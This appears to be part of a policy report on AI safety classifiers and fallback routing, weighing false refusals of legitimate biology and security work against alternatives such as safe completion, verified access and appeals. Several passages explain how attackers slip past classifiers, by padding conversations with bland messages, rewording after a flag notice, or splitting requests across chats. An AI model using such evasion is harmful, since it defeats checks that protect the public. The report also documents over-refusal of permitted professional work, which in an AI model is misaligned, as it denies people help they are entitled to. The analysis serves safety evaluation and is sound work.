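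It's also unclear which earlier safeguards Anthropic used for the comparison. If it used the stricter July classifier, some of the reduction may only have reversed the July increase. But the Fable 5.1 system card says the new safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, so they seem to have done more than reverse that increase.

In tests for the same system card, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. The company had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. To find the defensive work, it sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. These were real requests, but people who used Opus for such work may have had different habits from Fable's users.

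The best measure of what the safeguards cost comes from a benchmark. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a gap between their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reported these results:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |

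paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks with no cybersecurity in them. The gap also gives a rough minimum for how often they fired. A flagged task lowers the score only if Mythos would have solved it and the fallback model didn't. Leaving aside chance differences between runs, the safeguards must have affected at least about 5% of the tasks, and probably more, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of those it received.

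Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which supports the argument that most users are better off with a restricted Fable than with no Fable. But Fable 5 scored ten points below Opus 5, so by September somebody doing this kind of programming would have been better off with Opus 5, the nominally weaker model. Anthropic published no Mythos 5 score for this test, so we can't tell how much of Fable 5's deficit came from the safeguards.

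Benchmark scores also depend on how testers count a fallback. Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers in Fable's score, while Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever the model's safeguards intervened, but in most other tests it let Opus finish the task. Including Opus's answers measures what a user gets if the fallback works, while scoring interventions as failures measures what they get if it doesn't.

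Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that some of his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). He gave no numbers, and his business benefits when people spread their work over several models. Still, his account is one of the few reports of what people did, or wanted to do, after being flagged.

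Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos when it released version 5.2 on November 9, and said it had recently expanded its programmes for access to Mythos.

### What the figures leave out

The main figures on Fable count different things, so they can't form a single trend:

| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| under 5% | sessions with any fallback, June | Anthropic |
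| about 0.03% | traffic affected by the hidden limit, an estimate from June | Anthropic |
| roughly 8% | tasks in a benchmark index, before launch | Artificial Analysis |
| nearly 100% | biology and cybersecurity questions in a set of tests | Vals AI |
| about 85% fewer | biology-related fallbacks in tests, August | Anthropic |
| about 60% fewer | cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, September | Anthropic |

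We can't subtract the 85% and 60% reductions from the original 5%. Anthropic didn't say how much of that 5% came from biology or cybersecurity, and the July classifier had changed the total in between. A session can also contain several interventions, so the number of interventions can fall by 60% while the share of sessions with at least one falls by much less.

None of these figures gives the share of flags that were wrong. Anthropic could estimate that share by having experts review a random sample of flagged requests, then publish the results for each subject. The experts would sometimes disagree, particularly about dual-use research, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than another percentage reduction.

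Most of the false alarms seem to come from the classifiers rather than the model's own training. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the extra classifiers, the model refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests sent through the API, and 0.34% of them when given the Claude app's instructions. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, but they weren't a sample of professional biology or security work, so the model may refuse more often there.

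The number of harmful requests that got through is even harder to find. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning that they caught essentially everything in it. That's reassuring about the kinds of request in the test. In service, a missed request looks like an ordinary one, so nobody can count the misses without searching the unflagged traffic. A developer could reduce fallbacks by making the classifier more accurate or by letting more requests through, and outsiders can't tell how much of each has happened without the number of misses.

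As with voice assistants, the figures leave out people who have stopped using the system. For example, a biologist who gave up on Fable in June caused no fallbacks in August. This affects the 85% less than it affects any rate based on current traffic, because the 85% came from tests.

### The predictions against the record

The prediction of constant revision has the clearest support. In the 12 weeks from June 9 to September 1, Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards four times, although the model was unavailable for nearly three of those weeks. The changes mostly corrected choices Anthropic had made at launch, some of which it had always planned to change. Nobody has left one of these classifiers unchanged for a year, so we don't know how quickly it would get worse.

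There is less evidence on unforeseen requests. The best example besides ChatGPT's persona comes from the LessWrong commentary, whose writer couldn't ask Fable about its own system card. The card discusses biological weapons and hacking at length, so it would look alarming to a classifier even though Anthropic had published it.

Almost no evidence on rewording is public, because the companies hold the logs that would show it. Evidence about hidden switches is easier to find, but people angry about a switch are more likely to post about it than people who don't mind.

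| Prediction | Company measurements and actions | Outside tests and press reports | User accounts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors gather at the edges of categories and fall on particular professions | Fable 5.1 blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 | nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Lee's routine security work rerouted | supported, but partly a result of deliberate policy; no rates by profession |
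| Unforeseen requests land in the nearest restricted category | none | none | questions about ChatGPT's persona and Fable's system card | weak support |
| Users reword or leave | none | Perla's customers wanted to rely less on Claude | complaints, but no record of later behaviour | weak support for leaving; rewording untested |
| Category rules need constant revision | four changes to Fable's safeguards in 12 weeks | press accounts of the same changes | none | supported, though some changes were planned |
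| Unexplained switching costs more trust than explained switching | Anthropic apologised and made its hidden limit visible | protests from researchers and developers | anger at ChatGPT's silent switches; belief in July that Fable was "dumber" | consistent with the prediction, but no controlled comparison |

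## Which repairs and alternatives reduce the damage?

Clarifying questions and confirmation fix honest misunderstandings but do little against a user who lies. Judging the answer instead of the request works better against such users, but it withholds detail that experts may need. Verified access can give experts that detail, but it reduces privacy, adds delay and excludes some people.

### Asking the user

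When a label is uncertain, the system can ask the user to confirm or clarify it, and this worked well for the older routers. Confirmation caught most of the wrong labels in the Leicester trial, and the bank's router made far fewer mistakes on ambiguous calls when it asked a question first. However, the questions took time, and many callers still ended up with an operator.

Language models could also ask for clarification, but often don't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when their task is to analyse it, but rarely ask what it means when their task is to answer it. They ask even less often when given retrieved documents, whether or not the question is ambiguous. An assistant might therefore do better if it examined the request in a separate step before trying to answer.

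A developer can also instruct the model to ask what the user means. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. One kind told the model to refuse harmful requests, another to answer directly where that was safe, and another to clarify unclear intent. The prompts to clarify intent raised the share of replies that asked a question from 32.3% to 47.4%.

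They then applied signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a model distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones and how willing it is to refuse. H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

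criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model better separates unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means that it refuses more of both, the same trade-off as lowering a classifier's threshold for refusal. The average c was 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse. If d′ stays at 2.4, that change raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

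Telling models to clarify didn't improve their discrimination either. Their average d′ was 2.28 under those prompts, compared with 2.46 under prompts to answer directly. But the analysis counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, so questioning an attacker lowers a model's score. The experiment also assessed only the first reply, so it can't show whether the user's response would have helped. The automated labels are rough too, as a human rater agreed with only 69% of them in a check of 105 replies. Labeling errors may partly explain why a third of replies counted as questions even without the instruction, which seems inconsistent with the finding that models rarely ask.

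How useful a user's reply is depends on the question. Any attacker can prepare an answer to "Why do you want to know?", such as "I'm a nurse", so the reply barely changes the estimated odds of harm. Honest users may even be worse off for explaining themselves, as the students in the cyber defence competition were when they mentioned their authorisation.

A question about content works better, such as "Do you need to treat an exposure, or to store the substance safely?" The user's honesty then no longer matters much, because the assistant can confine its answer to the option chosen, and an attacker who falsely picks treatment gets advice on treatment. This helps only where the harmless options call for different information, which is often true of household chemicals and much less often of virology.

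### Keeping several intents open

The phone company's router at the start of this report discarded its second-best guess, that the customer wanted to dispute a charge. A system with belief tracking keeps a probability for every intent and updates them all after each turn. If the customer's goal stays the same, the update is Bayes' rule:

new p(intent) = p(words | intent) × old p(intent) / total

The total is the sum of the numerators for all the intents, so the new probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the router says "Tell me a bit more" instead of opening a fault form, and the customer answers, "Nobody told me I'd have to pay." For each intent, the third column gives an invented probability that a customer with that intent would say something like this.

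| Intent | Before | Chance of the remark | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a fault | 58% | 0.1 | 0.058 | 23.2% |
| Dispute a charge | 29% | 0.6 | 0.174 | 69.6% |
| Change plan | 8% | 0.1 | 0.008 | 3.2% |
| Close account | 5% | 0.2 | 0.010 | 4.0% |

The billing complaint now ranks above the fault, and the customer never had to start again. The method needs good estimates for the third column, which require many recorded conversations. It also allows only one goal at a time, so it lowers the probability of this customer's first complaint as it raises that of the second, even though the customer had both. Giving each intent its own yes-or-no probability avoids this.

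Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to respond to an ambiguous request with a single reply that lists the possible readings and answers each one, instead of choosing one intent. The training rewarded covering all the valid readings and penalized inventing extra readings of clear requests. On conversational questions and on translating questions into formal queries, the method covered more of the valid answers than the alternatives they compared it with. It also saves the user a round of clarifying questions. As a safety measure, it would need a further check, because a model that answers every reading of a dual-use request also answers the harmful one.

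A safety system could track the probability of harm over a conversation the way the router tracks intents. This should help people whose earlier messages make their work clear, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who raise some subject means harm, and that the system flags anyone whose probability of harm exceeds 0.1%. A suspicious request that harmful users are 50 times as likely to make would raise the probability to about 0.5%, which is above the threshold. Now suppose that the attacker first sends 20 bland messages about laboratory routine, and that the system assumes harmful users are 0.9 times as likely as others to send each one. The same request would then raise the probability to only about 0.06%, and the system would not flag it.

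0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

0.12 × 0.5% ≈ 0.06%

The same request now passes. The 0.9 is wrong because it rests on the assumption that harmful users rarely bother with bland messages. Anything easy to fake should have a ratio close to 1, which means that a long harmless conversation also counts for very little in an honest user's favor. Tracking is more useful for noticing harmful steps that a user has spread over many messages.

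### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training makes a model's response depend much less on a guess about the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues developed the method for GPT-5 and tested that model on the technical version of the fireworks request, which o3 had answered. GPT-5 withheld details such as currents and resistances. It referred the user to fire safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

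In the first stage of training, a model reads the written policy for a category of request, reasons about it and drafts a reply. In the second, developers train the model on those examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples show three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

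In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out replies and learns from a score. One grader rates safety s and another rates helpfulness h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

These invented scores show the effect on the fireworks request:

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
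| Standards, data sheets and template | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

A bare refusal earns as little reward as a dangerous answer, so the model learns to give useful help that is safe. A well-explained refusal gets credit because indirect help counts too.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. The test used to be whether a request sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions.

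Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons with refusal training. One was a controlled experiment on a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The other compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. Automated graders marked four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Between the products, safety rose by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, but some of that gain may come from GPT-5 being a better model overall.

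Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They could rate both replies as equally helpful.

| | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

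Helpfulness improved greatly and safety modestly. The unsafe replies were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair provides better evidence for the method itself. Safety on these prompts was equal, and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale.

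The controlled model's helpfulness score on malicious prompts rose by more than a full point. This is one of the most striking results, but the grading scale makes it weaker than it looks. A hard refusal gets a 1, the lowest mark, while safety education gets a 2 and suitable alternatives get a 3, so a model that refuses just as often but adds a paragraph of suggestions would score higher. The reviewers' preferences are more convincing because they don't depend on that scale.

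Hiding a harmful purpose helps a user much less under this design than under one that judges intent, because everyone gets the same answer. But an attacker can still ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them. Some answers are also harmful only because of what the user does with them, such as the phishing email that looks like an ordinary reminder. The design's main drawback is that experts get the template too, including a licensed fireworks technician who asks GPT-5 for ignition currents.

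Later research has taken up the idea without necessarily giving up refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) also argues that refusal-centred safety can be shallow and brittle, but it keeps the refusal boundary and steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives. This is a variation on safe completion and does not replicate OpenAI's results. OpenAI also kept using classifiers. By May 2026, a ChatGPT user who asked for a working attack on a published software flaw could get either a safe completion or a notice that the system had flagged the chat.

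### Checking who is asking

Verified access checks who users are instead of guessing what they intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to repair the software or someone about to attack it. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

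The label on a request can then stay the same while the permitted action varies with the user, much as TeliaSonera separated what callers said from how it handled them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows this with requests about a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites:

| Access | Write a working attack on the flaw | Run it against a live website |
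|---|---|---|
| Default | a flag, or safer alternatives such as a version scanner | no example |
| Verified defender | writes the attack, with a demonstration server | offers a defensive check instead |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | no example | builds the tool and tries it on a test service |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and doesn't intend it to be much more capable. It gives the model to a smaller group, with stronger verification and monitoring. Even verified defenders can't get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

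Anthropic's scheme for security work has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these terms:

| Tier | Examples of work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | responding to break-ins, analysing malware | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, developing attacks | organisations | up to 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
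| Specialized Access | authorised testing of power grids and similar systems | organisations | up to 25 | none |

The US government helps review every application for the top tier. It also helped develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives researchers access to Mythos with biology safeguards suited to professional work. By September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants and limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. By the release of version 5.2, life science researchers could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

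Verified identity is better evidence than a sentence in a prompt because it is harder to fake. If 80% of honest professionals who apply pass the checks but only 5% of attackers do, passing divides the odds of harm by 16, so a risk of one in 10,000 falls to about one in 160,000. Nobody has published the real figures, and the rules for admission don't show how many impostors get through. The check also doesn't detect a real scientist with a harmful purpose or a thief using a real scientist's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both require stronger account security from verified users, which addresses account theft.

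Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that, for this reason, identity checks have to come with monitoring. They take their model from banks, which must verify customers and then watch for suspicious payments. In their proposal for biological design tools, a research institution vouches for its scientists, software screens the designs they produce, and the tool's host watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared project. Flu vaccine researchers who generate sequences resembling viral proteins would trigger a review and then carry on. Someone who declared a study of mitochondrial genomes but produced the same sequences would face a closer look. A person rather than a program would decide whether to suspend anyone.

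Nobody has tried this proposal in the form Feldman and colleagues describe. Its use of context is still attractive, because reviewers can compare a request with a declared project. The shared list of excluded users is riskier. It is meant to stop offenders from moving to another company, but it would also spread one company's mistake to all the others.

In the example above, the 20% of honest professionals who fail stay in the restricted mode. The real rules suggest who they might be. Anthropic offers individuals only its lowest tier, and only on a paid plan. A small testing firm without an established credential needs a year-old business registration and two certified testers. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists grounds for caution unrelated to an applicant's honesty, such as the legal environment in their country or having mainly military, intelligence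 or police customers. In biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and compensate OpenAI if a breach of the terms leads to third-party claims. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

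Feldman and colleagues reply that people with no institutional affiliation have little reason to design potential pandemic agents alone, and that an institution could sponsor an outsider. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous design tools, but less so for a general assistant whose classifiers also catch students and freelance security researchers.

Those who do qualify must give up some privacy. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm, Persona, processes the data on Anthropic's behalf. Members of the cybersecurity programme must also accept data retention, unless their organisation has an exemption. Anthropic warns that even after approval, its classifiers may still block work that a tier allows.

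### Notices, reasons and appeals

Callers whom the router misunderstood could usually reach a person eventually. The nearest equivalent for a flagged user is a notice that something has happened, a reason, and a way to contest it. Anthropic supplied the notice when it reversed course on its hidden limit on AI development. OpenAI does a little more in its cybersecurity notice by telling users that the system flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, suggesting that they rephrase if that seems wrong, and linking to the application for trusted access.

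None of this is a real appeal, in which a person would review the conversation and could restore the stronger model. A rejected applicant to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but that concerns their status, not the request they needed answered.

The number of appeals may be manageable. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier flagged 10,098. If one flagged user in a hundred appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 17 hours. But a large service handles many times that traffic, reviewers would have to read private conversations, and attackers would appeal too. An appeal is most useful when it adds new evidence, such as a hospital's confirmation that the user works there, because a reviewer who sees only the same words as the classifier also has to guess.

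The main objection to visible safeguards is that they are easier to probe. A notice tells an attacker immediately that an attempt has failed, so they can reword it and try again. If each version has an independent 2% chance of getting through, 50 attempts succeed at least once with probability:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Without a notice, an attacker has to work out from the answer whether the system has weakened it. This advantage of secrecy is probably small against the attackers who matter most, because a capable attacker can compare answers from several accounts or test them against facts they already know. An ordinary user can do neither, and may rely on the bad answer.

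OpenAI's advice to rephrase helps both honest users and attackers. A company can tell users which category a message was flagged under without revealing the score or the words that triggered the flag. It can also count flags per account and slow down anyone who is flagged repeatedly. Toxicologists would run into that limit too, which is another reason to give them a verified route.

### A nurse asks about a toxin

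A nurse's patient receives botulinum toxin injections for muscle spasms and has begun to have trouble swallowing. The nurse asks an assistant, "How much botulinum toxin is too much for an adult?" Someone planning a poisoning could ask the same question. The table gives the likely result under each design if it works as intended.

| Design | What the nurse gets | What the poisoner gets |
|---|---|---|
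| Topic classifier with fallback | an answer from a weaker model | the same answer |
| Question about purpose | a full answer, one turn later | the same, after a lie |
| Question about content | advice on the patient's symptoms | the same advice, of little use to him |
| Belief tracking | a fuller answer if she has already discussed the patient | the same, if he invents a patient first |
| Safe completion | warning signs, prescribing limits and where to get urgent help | the same answer |
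| Verified access | a full answer, if her hospital has enrolled | the restricted answer, unless he has an approved account |
| Notice and appeal | a warning about the switch, and a review that may come too late | the same warning, which also tells him that the attempt failed |

Her question falls just outside Fable's current rules because it involves both clinical work and toxicology. The August rewrite allowed more clinical tasks, but Anthropic still sends toxicology to Opus 5. The fallback may not matter much here, because prescribing limits for a licensed drug are standard reference material that a weaker model can probably explain well.

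Verification works poorly for her. Anthropic's identity check doesn't accept employee badges, and a passport doesn't show her profession, so her employer would have to vouch for her. OpenAI's biology terms list clinical work as an approved use, but the hospital has to apply, and it can't do that while the patient is struggling to swallow.

Safe completion is the best fit, but it still requires a difficult judgement. A poisoner might want the same number she does, so somebody has to decide whether stating it would materially help him. For published prescribing limits, it probably wouldn't. A question about how to give the toxin without the patient noticing would deserve a different answer, whoever asked it.

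A good reply to the nurse would start with the symptoms that need urgent treatment and tell her to contact a doctor and a poison centre at once. The centre's staff can ask about the patient and ring the ward back to check who is calling, which no classifier can do from a sentence.
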